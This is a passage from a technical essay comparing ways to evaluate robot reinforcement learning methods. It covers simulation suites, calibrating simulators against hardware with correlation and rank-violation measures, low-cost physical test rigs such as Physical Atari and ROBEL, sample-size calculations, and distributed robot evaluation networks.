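Supporters of simulation can answer that the same statistical requirements are much harder to meet on hardware. Javed and colleagues' joystick robot needed six hours to learn an Atari game, so a hundred runs would take 25 days for one algorithm and one game. Researchers who can't complete enough runs in simulation would complete even fewer on a robot. Simulation is therefore better for comparisons that need many runs, but this does not make five simulated runs sufficient.

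Jordan and colleagues recommend using benchmarks as a check, not as proof. They call for more cautious claims about how methods rank and for targeted experiments that are practical to repeat. That advice favours isolating a challenge, provided the researcher uses the simulator to explain a method's behaviour and not just to produce a higher score.

### Simulations of real applications

Some newer suites focus on one kind of difficulty, such as safe-control-gym for safety constraints and Robust-Gymnasium for noise and changed dynamics. Another, Gym4ReaL, simulates six applications, using real data for several of them. Salaorni and colleagues compared standard learning algorithms with simple rules in each application.

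| Application | What the policy decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dam | How much water to release each day | Better than all four rules |
| Lift | Whether to go up, go down or open the doors | Shorter waits than under any of the rules |
| Home battery | How much energy to store or trade | Higher profit, but very variable |
| Robot arm | Where to grip small parts and in what order | Better than a fixed grip or a random order |
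| Currency trading | Whether to bet on the euro, against it or neither | No consistent advantage |
| Town water supply | Which pumps to run | More reliable supply than under any of the rules |

The dam environment represents Lake Como in northern Italy and uses daily records of water level, inflow and demand from 1946 to 2010, which makes it very different from a cart-pole. Salaorni and colleagues trained the policy on 52 of those years and tested it on the other 13, where it avoided overflows much more effectively than the rules did. The robot arm handles metal hinges from the car industry. Its policy chooses where the arm should grip but doesn't control the individual joints, because factories usually can't modify a commercial robot's controller.

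The results are encouraging, but most of the baselines were weak. The four rules used for comparison at the dam were to release a random amount, the middle of the allowed range, the maximum, or a moving average of past demand. The comparison omits the lake's human operators, although researchers could reconstruct their decisions from the records. The water network is a stronger test because one of its rules is the control scheme supplied with the network's model. The number of runs is also still small, with six seeds for the trading results and five for the arm's picking order.

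All six applications are still simulations, with simplifications an engineer would notice. The simulated lift, for example, moves at constant speed, its passengers board instantly, and its doors can open between floors. Salaorni and colleagues warn that strong performance in the suite does not guarantee equivalent performance in a real deployment.

The added realism also makes it harder to trace a failure to a single challenge. Salaorni and colleagues classify their tasks by features such as camera input and changing conditions, but not by delay, and currency trading is the only task they class as having changing conditions. If a policy does badly there, the cause could be the changing market, the noise in the prices or the information missing from its readings.

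The simulated tasks are also tailored to particular domains. The battery task uses Italian electricity prices and household demand, and one kind of battery. To simulate a reservoir other than Lake Como, researchers would need specialist knowledge to set the parameters and many years of good records, which Salaorni and colleagues say may be difficult to obtain.

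## The view that a calibrated simulator can stand in for the machine

Engineers can also use real data to correct a simulator until it behaves like a particular machine. On this view, a team should measure its robot, adjust the simulator to match, do nearly all its training and testing in simulation, and return to the robot for a short final check. An imperfect simulator can still show whether a new method beats an old one, because it can rank the two correctly even if both scores are too high.

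Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) argue in *Sim2Real Predictivity* that if scores in a simulator closely track scores on the robot, researchers can develop and test methods "purely in simulation". This would save a lot of time, since scoring nine navigation policies took them 40.5 hours on a robot and less than a minute in the simulator.

### Where the differences arise

Aljalbout and colleagues divide the differences between simulator and machine into four groups.

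- **Dynamics.** Most simulators treat a robot's limbs as perfectly rigid, but real ones bend and vibrate under load. Contact is harder still, because materials deform and surfaces alternate between sticking and slipping.
- **Perception.** Simulated cameras often omit lens flare and the distortion that a moving camera produces. Real depth sensors lose data at the edges of objects.
- **Actuation.** Most simulators assume that a motor delivers the commanded torque instantly and in exact proportion to the command. Real motors lag, ignore very small commands, and drive gears that have some play in them. The manufacturer's own software may also smooth or limit commands, and users often can't inspect it.
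- **System design.** Messages between a robot's components arrive late or get lost. Real robots also have safety mechanisms, such as virtual walls, that the simulated version usually lacks.

Some of these differences are easier to correct than others. An engineer can fix a simulated arm that is too light by changing one number, but changing numbers can't make a simulated fingertip bend if the simulator has no equation for bending.

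### Estimating masses, friction and delays

System identification means estimating a simulator's physical parameters from measurements of the machine. A typical procedure has five steps:

1. Send the machine a varied series of commands and record how it moves, or take existing recordings.
2. Start the simulated machine in the same position and replay the same commands.
3. Measure how far the simulated motion departs from the recording.
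4. Adjust the parameters and replay the commands until the error stops falling.
5. Check the result on recordings that played no part in the fitting.

The quantity to reduce is the replay error, where θ stands for the parameters, *T* for the number of timesteps, and *s* for the state of the simulated or real machine:

$$E(\theta)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\lVert s_t^{\text{sim}}(\theta)-s_t^{\text{real}}\right\rVert$$

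The replay has to be "open-loop", meaning that the commands stay the same whatever happens. A policy that reacted to the simulated motion would correct some of the errors the engineer is trying to measure.

Different simulator parameters can produce the same motion. Aljalbout and colleagues give the example of a robot pushing a block, where the resistance could come from a heavy block, a rough table or both. Suppose a push of 6 newtons accelerates the block at 1 metre per second squared. A 2-kilogram block with 4 newtons of friction fits this measurement, but so does a 1-kilogram block with 5 newtons. A second push of 8 newtons would distinguish them, because the heavier block would accelerate at 2 metres per second squared and the lighter one at 3. Calibration therefore requires recordings of varied enough motions to distinguish between such combinations of parameters.

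A delay is simpler to estimate. The engineer sends a sudden command, times how long the joint takes to start moving, and sets the simulator to delay each command by that long.

In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024), Li, Hsu and colleagues used this kind of fitting for a robot arm. They adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints, which determine how hard each joint pulls towards its target and how strongly it resists fast movement. The recordings came from public datasets, so the fitting needed no new robot time. When the simulated arm replayed a successful pick-up of a drinks can, its gripper missed the can with the real controller's settings but grasped it with the fitted ones.

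### Learned models of motors

If the simulator's equations for a motor are too simple, an engineer can replace them with a neural network. The engineer moves the joint in many ways and logs the commands, the joint's position and speed, and the torque it delivers. The network learns to predict the torque from the last few commands and readings, because a lagging motor's torque depends partly on earlier commands.

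The engineer then places the network between the policy and the simulated body. At each step the policy issues a command, the network converts it into the torque the real motor would probably have produced, and the simulator calculates how the body moves.

A related technique, the residual model, keeps the existing simulator and learns only its errors. Aljalbout and colleagues describe one that adds missing aerodynamic forces to a model of a fast drone, and another that corrects a simulation of a soft robotic arm. A different approach alters the commands before they reach the simulated robot, so that its next state is closer to the real robot's.

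These networks are reliable only for movements similar to those in the recordings. If the engineer recorded a robot walking slowly and the policy then learns to jump, the network has to extrapolate the torques.

### Comparing scores from the simulator and the machine

A small replay error shows that the simulator reproduces certain movements. To find out whether it also predicts which policy is better, researchers score the same set of policies in the simulator and on the machine, then correlate the scores. Kadian and colleagues named the result the Sim2Real Correlation Coefficient. It is the ordinary Pearson correlation, where *x*ᵢ is policy *i*'s score in simulation, *y*ᵢ is its score on the machine, and a bar marks an average:

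$$r=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

A value of 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line, 0 means no linear relationship, and −1 means a falling straight line. The table gives invented success rates for five policies on two machines.

| Policy | Simulator | Machine 1 | Machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 60% | 20% |
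| B | 90% | 50% | 30% |
| C | 85% | 45% | 45% |
| D | 80% | 30% | 50% |
| E | 75% | 20% | 60% |

Every policy does worse on both machines than in the simulator, with an average drop of 44 percentage points on each. On machine 1, the policies rank in the same order as in the simulator (correlation 0.99), so a researcher who picked policy A in the simulator would have picked the best one. On machine 2, the order is reversed (correlation −0.99), and the same researcher would have picked the worst. The reversal could happen if the policies that scored highest in the simulator did so by exploiting its errors.

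Li and colleagues point out two weaknesses of the Pearson correlation. It is lower when the points lie on a curve, even if the simulator ranks the policies correctly, and it can change drastically with small measurement errors when all the policies perform about equally well. They added a second measure, Mean Maximum Rank Violation (MMRV). For each policy, they find the others that the simulator puts in the wrong order relative to it, and take the largest difference in robot score between it and any of them. MMRV is the average of these differences over all policies. In the invented example it is 0 for machine 1 and 0.33 for machine 2. A low value means that any policies in the wrong order performed similarly on the robot, so choosing the wrong one would reduce performance only slightly.

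### Navigation before and after correcting the simulator

Kadian and colleagues wanted to know whether the results of the 2019 Habitat Challenge, a navigation contest held entirely in simulation, would hold on a robot. They used reinforcement learning to train nine policies in the contest's simulator. Each had to guide a small wheeled robot to given coordinates using camera images. They scanned a laboratory room containing cardboard obstacles and built a replica of it in the simulator. On the robot, each policy made three attempts at each of five routes in each of three obstacle layouts, for a total of 405 runs.

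With the simulator set as in the contest, the correlation between success rates in simulation and on the robot was only 0.18. Almost every policy succeeded nearly every time in simulation, but success rates on the robot varied widely. A second score, which also penalises detours, had a correlation of 0.60, and nine of the 36 pairs of policies changed order between simulation and the robot.

Much of the problem came from how the simulator handled collisions. The simulated robot slid along walls when it hit them, and the policies had learned to use this to cut corners. The real robot stopped when it touched something. Kadian and colleagues turned sliding off and tried 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best setting raised the correlation to 0.84 for success and 0.88 for the score that penalises detours, and reduced the number of reversed pairs to five.

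That setting had no movement error, although the error model came from measurements of the same type of robot. The error model made the simulator look more realistic but made it less predictive, and Kadian and colleagues suggest that the model may not have matched real conditions.

These correlations come from only nine policies, so a measured correlation of 0.84 has an approximate 95% confidence interval of about 0.4 to 0.97.

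### Robot arms, from SIMPLER to 2026

Li and colleagues built SIMPLER, which simulates two laboratory setups for robot arms. Besides fitting the joints, they pasted photographs of the real room behind the simulated scene and copied the colours of real objects onto simulated ones. They tested policies that take camera images and a written instruction as input and had learned from recordings of real robots. The table shows success rates for picking up a drinks can, with RT-1 listed at three stages of training.

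| Policy | Robot | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1, 15% of training | 92% | 71% |
| RT-2-X | 91% | 79% |
| RT-1, fully trained | 85% | 86% |
| RT-1-X | 76% | 57% |
| Octo-Base | 29% | 17% |
| RT-1, start of training | 13% | 3% |

The correlation is 0.98 and the MMRV is 0.03, yet the simulator ranks the top three policies in reverse order. Each policy had 75 attempts on the robot, so the differences among those three could be due to chance. Without the two weakest policies, the correlation falls to 0.62. SIMPLER can clearly separate good policies from bad ones, but these results don't show that it can rank good policies that perform similarly.

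Across the three main tasks, which also included moving objects and opening drawers, Li and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.92 and an average MMRV of 0.06. Their detailed drawer results are slightly weaker than the summary figures, but this barely changes the averages.

They also measured how much the fitting mattered. On the can task, less accurate settings for how the arm's joints respond to commands raised the MMRV from 0.03 to as much as 0.10, but an eightfold change in the can's mass or the gripper's friction barely affected the correlation, which stayed between 0.96 and 0.99.

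SIMPLER also predicted some effects of changed conditions. When Li and colleagues replaced the table surface with an unfamiliar pattern, success fell by 25 percentage points on the robot and 24 in the simulator. Plain new colours lowered success by 4 points on the robot and 2 in the simulator. In the simulator, Octo-Base had also been unusually sensitive to the colour of the robot's arm. When Li and colleagues then wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base's success rate fell from 29% to zero, while RT-1-X still succeeded in 52% of attempts. These changes were visual, and Li and colleagues did not test whether SIMPLER predicts the effect of a longer delay or a worn joint.

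The most recent results are also encouraging for simple grasping. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between its simulated results and those of 752 real attempts at picking up objects. It took its real scores from outside evaluations, including RoboArena, a project that makes physical comparisons of robot policies easier to repeat. The correlations were positive but less certain for opening and closing things, where fewer real attempts were available.

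Preparing the objects and scenes for SIMPLER took some manual work, most of it on furniture with moving parts, such as the cabinet. *SimFoundry* (2026) automates scene creation and evaluates the scenes with Pearson correlation and MMRV. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), which concerns robot policies that follow written instructions, argues that researchers should establish a simulator's usefulness with paired measurements rather than assume it from realistic images. Aljalbout and colleagues still list calibration for this purpose as an open question.

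### The evidence from TriFinger

SIMPLER's tasks mostly involve rigid objects, which simulators handle best. *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware* (Gürtler, Blaes and colleagues, 2023) studied a harder case, a robot with three soft-tipped fingers that pushes or lifts a cube. It compared methods for offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from recordings without practising on the machine.

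To make the recordings, Gürtler and colleagues trained expert policies in simulation, with randomly varied physics and a realistic camera delay. They then ran them in a second simulator and on six real robots. The pushing expert succeeded in 95% of simulated attempts and 92% of real ones, while the lifting expert succeeded in 87% and 66%. Performance on the robots varied so much between training runs that they tried 20 policies on the hardware and kept the best. A typical policy would probably have lost more than the 21 points that the lifting expert lost.

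Next, they trained five offline algorithms on the simulated recordings and tested them in the simulator, then trained the same algorithms on the real recordings and tested them on the robots. In the lifting task, with settings tuned in simulation, four of the algorithms had success rates between 80% and 84% in the simulator, but between 28% and 54% on the robots. The fifth failed in both. Two of the four had tied at 84% in the simulator, but on the robots one reached 54% and the other 31%.

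Gürtler and colleagues concluded that complex contact and the bending of the fingertips and limbs, which their simulator did not model, likely caused the difference. Noise did not explain it, since success fell only slowly as they raised the simulated noise to twice the level they had measured on the robots. The simulator already included delays.

This does not directly test the correlation method, because each algorithm produced one policy from simulated recordings and a different one from real recordings. The scores may be lower partly because the real recordings were hard to learn from. A supporter of calibration could also argue that the simulator was not fully calibrated, and that a residual model might supply the missing contact forces. But that model would have to learn from recordings of real fingers touching real cubes, and checking whether it worked would require another round of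 tests on the robots.

### The circularity objection

Calibrating a simulator requires the machine twice, once to fit the simulator and again to check it, even though calibration is supposed to save time on the machine. Even the general procedure that Aljalbout and colleagues recommend includes tests on the real system, followed by further adjustment and retraining.

Kadian and colleagues chose the simulator settings that gave the highest correlation with their robot runs, then reported the correlation for those same runs. Some of the improvement in correlation may therefore be specific to the nine policies and the room they tested. They could have reduced this risk by choosing the settings using some of the policies and checking them on the rest.

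Li and colleagues avoided part of the problem. They fitted the simulated joints to recorded movements rather than to the policies' success rates, and the gift-paper test checked a prediction the simulator had already produced. But they still needed paired tests covering about 1,500 episodes to show that SIMPLER worked.

The best reply to the objection is that a laboratory has to calibrate a simulator only once and can then use it many times. Kadian and colleagues' robot spent 4.5 hours on each policy. Testing another 50 in the same room would take 225 hours on the robot but only minutes in the simulator. Laboratories with identical robots might also share a calibration. Gürtler and colleagues found no significant loss when they moved their policies to a robot that had supplied none of the recordings, although the joystick policies of Javed and colleagues lost points on a second machine.

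This reply depends on the correlation holding for untested policies. That is reasonable for policies like those in SIMPLER, which learned from real recordings and had no opportunity to exploit the simulator's errors. It is riskier for reinforcement learning inside the simulator, because training rewards any behaviour that raises the simulated score. The wall-sliding policies were trained this way, and a later policy could exploit an error that the original nine did not.

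A remedy for delay may change a policy's score by only a few points. A high correlation between simulated and real scores across policies of very different skill does not show that the simulator can detect an effect that small. To check, a team would have to run policies with and without the remedy on the robot, at more than one delay, which would be most of the physical test that the simulator was supposed to replace.

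## The view that methods must be tested on physical machines, and what that costs

A simulator contains only the difficulties that its developers knew about and chose to program. Researchers who insist on physical tests argue that a method must also handle difficulties nobody anticipated, and that these appear only on a physical machine. In early tests of Javed and colleagues' joystick robot, for example, the robot's jerky movement wore out the joystick. This surprised them because people use the same model for long periods without trouble. A simulated joystick would not have worn out unless someone had thought to program the wear.

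*Setting up a Reinforcement Learning Task with a Real-World Robot* (2018) lists several less dramatic features of physical tasks that simulated studies also rarely examine: the time between actions, the kind of connection between computer and robot, whether commands set a joint's speed or its position, and the delays that arise when a computer does several things at once.

### Four algorithms on three commercial robots

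Researchers from the same group then ran what they described as the first extensive comparison of learning algorithms on several physical robots (Mahmood, Korenkevych and colleagues, 2018, *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms on Real-World Robots*). They chose commercially available robots and gave each one two tasks.

| Robot | Task | Time for one training run |
|---|---|---|
| UR5, an industrial arm | Reach a point using two joints | About 3 hours |
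| UR5 | Reach a point using all six joints | About 4 hours |
| A single Dynamixel motor | Turn to a given angle | About 45 minutes |
| A single Dynamixel motor | Follow a moving angle | About 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Create 2, a hobby version of a robot vacuum cleaner | Drive forward without hitting a wall | About 2 hours |
| Create 2 | Dock with a charging station | At least 3 hours 45 minutes |

Mahmood and colleagues tested four algorithms that were popular or promising at the time: TRPO, PPO, DDPG and Soft Q-learning. Each has settings that a researcher must choose before learning starts, such as how far to adjust the network after each batch of experience. On two of the tasks, they tried 30 random combinations of these settings per algorithm. They then used each algorithm's best combination from the two-joint reaching task on the four tasks not included in the search. The study took more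 than 450 runs and 950 hours of robot time.

The same algorithm could learn well or learn nothing depending on its settings, which sometimes mattered more than the choice of algorithm. DDPG did poorly on all its tasks. The other three algorithms improved with practice on all of theirs, but their ranking changed from task to task. Simple hand-written programs beat the learned policies overall, in some tasks by a large margin. The learned policies were more competitive at docking, which had no obvious scripted solution.

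Mahmood and colleagues showed that learning directly on robots was practical. They did not run the same comparison in simulation, so their rankings cannot show what a simulated test would have missed. The unplanned problems on the robots are better evidence of that. Soft Q-learning explored so aggressively that the Dynamixel motor often overheated and overnight runs failed. The Create 2 could not run unattended while tethered to a computer because its cable needed untangling. One of the two Create 2 robots had two dead wall sensors, but this did not appear to affect learning, possibly because the four working sensors were arranged symmetrically.

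### Robots designed to be broken and repaired

A robot used for reinforcement learning must withstand days of collisions, but industrial arms are built for precise, supervised work. *ROBEL* (Ahn, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) introduced two robots designed for learning. D'Claw has three fingers and nine motorised joints, costs about $3,500 and takes four hours to build. D'Kitty has four legs and twelve joints, costs about $4,200 and takes six hours. A motor drives each joint directly, and a laboratory can replace a broken motor without rebuilding the robot.

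The tasks include turning a knob-like object to a given angle, keeping it turning at a constant speed, standing up, and walking to a target. Ahn and colleagues supplied simulated versions for quick prototyping but wanted only hardware results to count as benchmark scores. They only partly met this standard with their own baselines, training the D'Claw policies on the physical robot but the D'Kitty policies in simulation.

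They also counted how often a policy came close to or exceeded limits on joint position, speed and motor current, and treated a task as solved only if there were no violations. Two learned policies turned the object successfully but still had many violations. The reward alone would not have revealed this, although a simulator can count violations too, as the realworldrl-suite does.

### How Physical Atari works

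In Physical Atari, Javed and colleagues kept costs down by giving a small robot a task that needs little strength and resets itself, rather than by making a walking or grasping robot cheaper. Two servos (motors that move to a commanded position and hold it) tilt the game's joystick, and a third presses the fire button. A Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer, runs the game on a five-inch screen at 60 frames a second. A desktop computer turns images from a camera into joystick commands.

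The learning program gets information from the game only through the camera. Square black-and-white markers in the corners of the screen show it where the picture is, and two more at the side encode the reward.

The joystick robot's purchased parts cost about $400, and a consumer 3D printer makes the rest in about 12 hours. Javed and colleagues say the whole system costs less than $1,000.

Javed and colleagues measured the rig's response time by timing movements between different joystick positions, averaging 30 trials for each. Most movements took close to 165 milliseconds, or about five frames at 30 frames a second, but a few took between 123 and 131 milliseconds, or about four frames. The delay therefore depends on which movement the policy chooses, whereas the simulated delays described earlier last a fixed number of steps.

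To test reliability, they had the program learn six games, including Pong and Ms. Pac-Man, for five and a half hours at a time, with at least four runs per game. It improved on every game, with consistent results across runs. The experiments took nearly 145 hours, and nobody had to intervene.

### The high-current reflex

The team had to make several repairs to get to that point. Screws worked loose, so they added thread-locking compound. The plastic gears in the first servos wore out, so they bought servos with metal gears. A plastic connecting piece broke on one robot, so they replaced that part with metal versions on all three of its servos.

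The worn joystick was harder to fix. Each servo uses a PID controller to reach its target position, and the manufacturer's settings made the controller react strongly to the present error, which produced the jerky movement. Javed and colleagues reduced that reaction and relied more on the accumulated error. The stick then moved smoothly, but if something stopped a servo from reaching its target, the accumulated error kept growing and so did the current, until the servo shut down and someone had to restart it by hand.

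Their solution was a "high-current reflex", a short program that runs in a fast loop alongside the learned policy:

1. Read the current that each servo is drawing.
2. If it exceeds 1,200 milliamps, set the servo's target to its present position, so that it stops pushing.
3. Switch off its torque for one millisecond, then switch it on again.

The reflex does not depend on what the policy has learned, so it protects the servos even when the policy is new and acting almost at random. With the reflex and the smoother settings, the same joystick lasted weeks of continuous use without significant wear.

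### Moving a policy to an identical robot

The test described earlier also used this system. Policies for all six games scored lower on a second robot of the same design, which had its own joystick, and scores dropped most in games that depend on precise timing.

Javed and colleagues let learning continue on two games after the switch to a new robot and joystick, and the scores rose. They conclude that a robot should keep adapting after deployment. This is plausible, but some of the improvement may have come from more practice, which could also have raised scores on the original robot. A third group of policies that kept learning on the original robot would have separated the effect of practice from that of adapting to the new hardware. Because the robot and the joystick changed together, the experiment also doesn't show which caused the drop in scores.

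Tiny differences between two copies of the same robot were enough to make a Pong policy miss the ball. Few developers would think to simulate these differences, which is a reason to test on physical machines. But if a policy's score changes from one copy to another, a score from one machine is weak evidence about any other.

### A measured gap on a camera and a keyboard

Javed and colleagues left the comparison with policies trained in simulation to later work. Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*, using a rig they designed for research on the Internet of Things, which connects sensors and devices in places such as buildings and traffic systems. A camera films the Atari game Breakout on one computer, and a learning program on a second computer sends key presses through a small circuit board that imitates a keyboard. The parts cost less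 than $400, excluding the computers.

They trained three policies with the same algorithm for 10 million steps each. The first learned in an ordinary simulator, where the game waits for each action and the policy receives perfect images. The second received images from the camera, but the game still waited. The third used the full rig, on which the game ran continuously at 60 frames a second and each key press lasted 116 milliseconds, the average for human typists. Each score below is the average of the middle half of results from 100 test games, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is an average human player.

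| Where the policy learned | Training time | Score in simulator | Score with camera | Score on full rig |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 0.3 days | 11.6 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Camera, game waits | 8.2 days | – | 0.65 | – |
| Full rig | 19.1 days | – | – | 0.49 |

The policy trained in the simulator fell from more than eleven times the human level to almost random play on the physical system. The camera alone was enough to cause this, because the score collapsed even when the game paused until the policy acted. The images were slightly darker, blurred and distorted, which would not stop a person from playing.

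The gap is this large partly because of the set-up. The simulated policy learned only from perfect images, whereas a team planning to use it with a camera would normally vary the brightness, position and blur during training. Zhou and colleagues' figure of 11.6 is for a policy without this preparation, and a prepared one might lose much less. They also trained only one policy in each condition and used only one game.

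Training on the hardware did not make the policies robust either. When Zhou and colleagues shifted the cropped camera image up by five pixels, the scores of the two physically trained policies fell from 0.65 and 0.49 to about 0.02. Each policy had learned to play with the camera in only one position. A policy trained on a single rig encounters only the conditions that happen to occur there, just as one trained in a simulator encounters only the difficulties its developers thought of.

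### Price, wear and staff time

Of the objections to testing on physical machines, price has weakened the most. A laboratory can now study learning on hardware for less than $1,000, or about $4,000 if the robot needs fingers or legs. Some experiments still require far more. Zhou and colleagues report that OpenAI's work with a robot hand used 16 tracking cameras, three colour cameras and a team of 16 people, and an experiment on cooling a data centre would need a building full of servers.

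ROBEL provides the best figures on wear. Over 12 months, two sites recorded these approximate totals:

| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Training hours | 9,000 | 5,000 |
| Motors bought | 150 | 40 |
| Motors broken | 19 | 10 |

About one motor broke for every 480 hours of training. This rate includes the period when Ahn and colleagues were still developing the robots, so motors should break less often in a finished robot. At this rate, a 100-hour experiment has roughly a one-in-five chance of breaking a motor, which is inconvenient but affordable when the motor is cheap and easy to replace.

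Wear can also distort a comparison. If a team tests the old method in March and the new one in April, the new method runs on a robot with looser screws and weaker gears. Alternating between the methods reduces this problem. Mahmood and colleagues took a similar precaution with their two Create 2 robots, one of which had dead sensors, by running every algorithm equally often on each.

Staff time depends mostly on resets, which means returning everything to its starting position after each attempt. An Atari game restarts by itself. A reaching arm can also move itself back, and the UR5 ran for days without help. For docking, Mahmood and colleagues programmed the Create 2 to find its charger with the manufacturer's routine and then back away before the next attempt. Tasks with loose objects take more staff time, because someone has to, for example, put a cup back on the table and wipe up spilled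 water.

### Damage and injury

Researchers have made learning on hardware safe mainly by restricting what the machine can do. Mahmood and colleagues limited the UR5's joints to 0.3 radians (17 degrees) per second in the two-joint task and kept its fingertip within an area of 70 by 50 centimetres. Physical Atari uses its reflex for safety, and the keyboard rig of Zhou and colleagues has no moving parts.

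The ROBEL figures show how often parts broke but do not cover injuries to people, and tests on these small machines could not show how often a large one would hurt someone. The limits also exclude some behaviour that a robustness test should cover. An arm restricted to 17 degrees a second never has to stop quickly, so delay hardly affects it.

In some systems even a brief mistake is unacceptable. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a power grid whose circuit breakers take time to open and close. A policy trained in a simulator without those delays might switch several breakers too quickly and cause a short circuit, a fire or a blackout. This is a strong argument for testing the policy against real delays, but testing it on a working grid could cause the same accidents.

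### How many trials a comparison needs

Suppose an existing method succeeds in 80% of attempts and a new one in 90%. With 20 attempts each, the worse method would do at least as well as the better one about a quarter of the time. The standard formula for the number of trials per method is

$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true success rates. The two *z* values come from the bell curve and depend on how certain the answer should be. Researchers commonly accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (*z* = 1.96) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (*z* = 0.84). For success rates of 80% and 90%, this gives 7.85 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 197 trials per method. At one minute per trial, including the reset, testing both methods takes about 6.5 hours.

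| Success rates to distinguish | Trials per method | Robot time for both |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 90% | 29 | 1 hour |
| 80% and 90% | 197 | 6.6 hours |
| 85% and 90% | 683 | 23 hours |
| 88% and 90% | 3,838 | 128 hours |

A day of robot time is therefore enough to confirm a large improvement, so the objection that physical tests can never be statistically sound is too strong. Small improvements take much longer to confirm, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the robot time needed. Testing a remedy for delay that adds two percentage points would take more than three 40-hour weeks.

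These figures apply to two finished policies. A claim about a method concerns all the policies it might produce, and these can differ greatly, as Gürtler and colleagues saw on the TriFinger robots. Testing a method therefore means training it several times, and each run on Physical Atari takes five and a half hours. Five runs for each of two methods would add 55 hours, and five is far below the hundred or more that Jordan and colleagues found necessary for reliable rankings in simulation. The formula also assumes that trials are independent, which is doubtful if a motor warms up during testing. Testing for rare safety violations takes many more trials still.

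Better measurement can reduce the number of trials needed. A robot that carries a cup most of the way and then drops it has done better than one that never found the cup, but both count as failures if only successes are recorded. When two policies are compared, starting both from the same position also removes some of the chance variation.

### Repeating a result elsewhere

Physical experiments can be fairly repeatable on the same machine. Mahmood and colleagues reran TRPO with the same random seed on five of their tasks. In simulation the repeated runs would have been identical. On the robots they stayed similar in four tasks and diverged in the fifth, where the Create 2 drove around its arena and small differences in its position accumulated.

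Experiments are harder for another group to repeat, sometimes for reasons unrelated to hardware. *A Survey on Reproducibility by Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) describes an attempt to repeat the UR5 reaching task with only two of the four algorithms, because the other two needed modified code that Mahmood and colleagues could not publish for legal reasons.

Ahn and colleagues had a second group, 60 miles away, build D'Claw robots from written instructions and a few clarifications by email. Training gave similar results at both sites, and policies also worked on robots they had not been trained on. Physical Atari policies did not transfer as well, perhaps because moving a Pong paddle requires more exact timing than slowly turning a knob. Zhou and colleagues expect policies to transfer poorly between copies of their rig, so they recommend that other laboratories build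 the rig and repeat the training. Those laboratories can then check whether one method still beats another, even if none of the scores match.

### Shared robots and distributed evaluation

One response to these difficulties is to share robots. Gaoyue Zhou's master's thesis (2023) describes a benchmark in which researchers remotely submit policies to a common set of robots. Every policy runs on the same hardware, and laboratories without a robot can take part, but a central facility can offer only a few tasks in a few scenes.

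*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) let evaluators at seven universities choose their own tasks and scenes instead of requiring identical conditions. All of them used the same kind of robot arm. A central server gave each evaluator two policies without identifying them. The evaluator ran one after the other from closely matched starting positions, scored each from 0 to 100 for progress, and recorded which did better.

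To turn such pairs into a ranking, researchers often use the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each policy a strength θ and sets the probability that policy A beats policy B to

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_A-\theta_B)}}$$

Equal strengths give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 1 gives about 73%. Atreya and colleagues extended the model to allow for tasks of different difficulty, because when two policies both fail a task, we learn little about their relative strength.

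They collected 612 comparisons among seven policies. To check the resulting ranking, they also ran all seven policies on all the tasks, which took 4,284 episodes. The distributed method came closer to this exhaustive ranking than conventional testing at a single site did with the same number of episodes.

The largest effort so far, *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), collected 5,699 paired comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, libraries, food courts and factories. It compared eight systems, of which five were built specifically to control robots from images and written instructions and three were general-purpose AI models. The ranking reached about 90% agreement with the final one after 400 to 500 comparisons when the researchers chose the most informative pairs, and after roughly 1,000 when they chose pairs at random.

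Nguyen and colleagues also tested how policies adapted to specific tasks on four kinds of robot. The policies' rankings agreed only weakly across robots, with a score of 0.24 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). The tasks differed between robots too, so the hardware may not be the only cause. Even so, the weak agreement is a reason not to draw general conclusions from one machine. On the humanoid robot, no policy completed any of the five tasks, but the policies' average progress ranged from 13% to 23%, a difference that counting only successes would have hidden.

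Shared testing still requires labour. Nguyen and colleagues hired up to 30 full-time operators because they consider networks of students and volunteers difficult to sustain. They have promised academic laboratories and partners 10,000 free hours of testing, which would help groups that have no robot.

Distributed evaluation is also poorly suited to testing whether a policy is robust to a single challenge, such as delay. Nguyen and colleagues note that RoboArena's open design makes it hard to change one factor at a time. If lighting, objects and tasks all vary, a ranking shows which policy works better overall, but not whether its remedy for delay contributed. A team could submit the same policy with and without the remedy, but detecting a small effect would still take thousands of comparisons. The networks also mostly evaluate finished policies, so they are of little use for studying learning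 on the robot.

### Where desktop rigs stop being enough

Price is no longer a good reason to avoid physically testing a method that is supposed to cope with delay, camera noise or small differences between machines. A desktop rig can run overnight without supervision, and several can run side by side. These rigs cannot hurt anyone, and their broken parts are cheap to replace.

However, Breakout and Pong are still simulated on these rigs, even though the camera, the timing and, in Physical Atari, the motors are real. A policy can do well at these games without having to deal with slippery ground, a bending fingertip or a heavy load.

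Heavier machines are more dangerous. A 50-kilogram robot moving at 2 metres a second has 100 joules of kinetic energy, 800 times as much as a 1-kilogram arm moving at half a metre a second. The high-current reflex is also hard to adapt to other machines. A joystick robot can go limp for a moment without harm, but a walking robot that went limp for long enough to relieve the strain might fall, and a drone would lose height. These machines need a fallback that keeps them under control, which is much harder to design.

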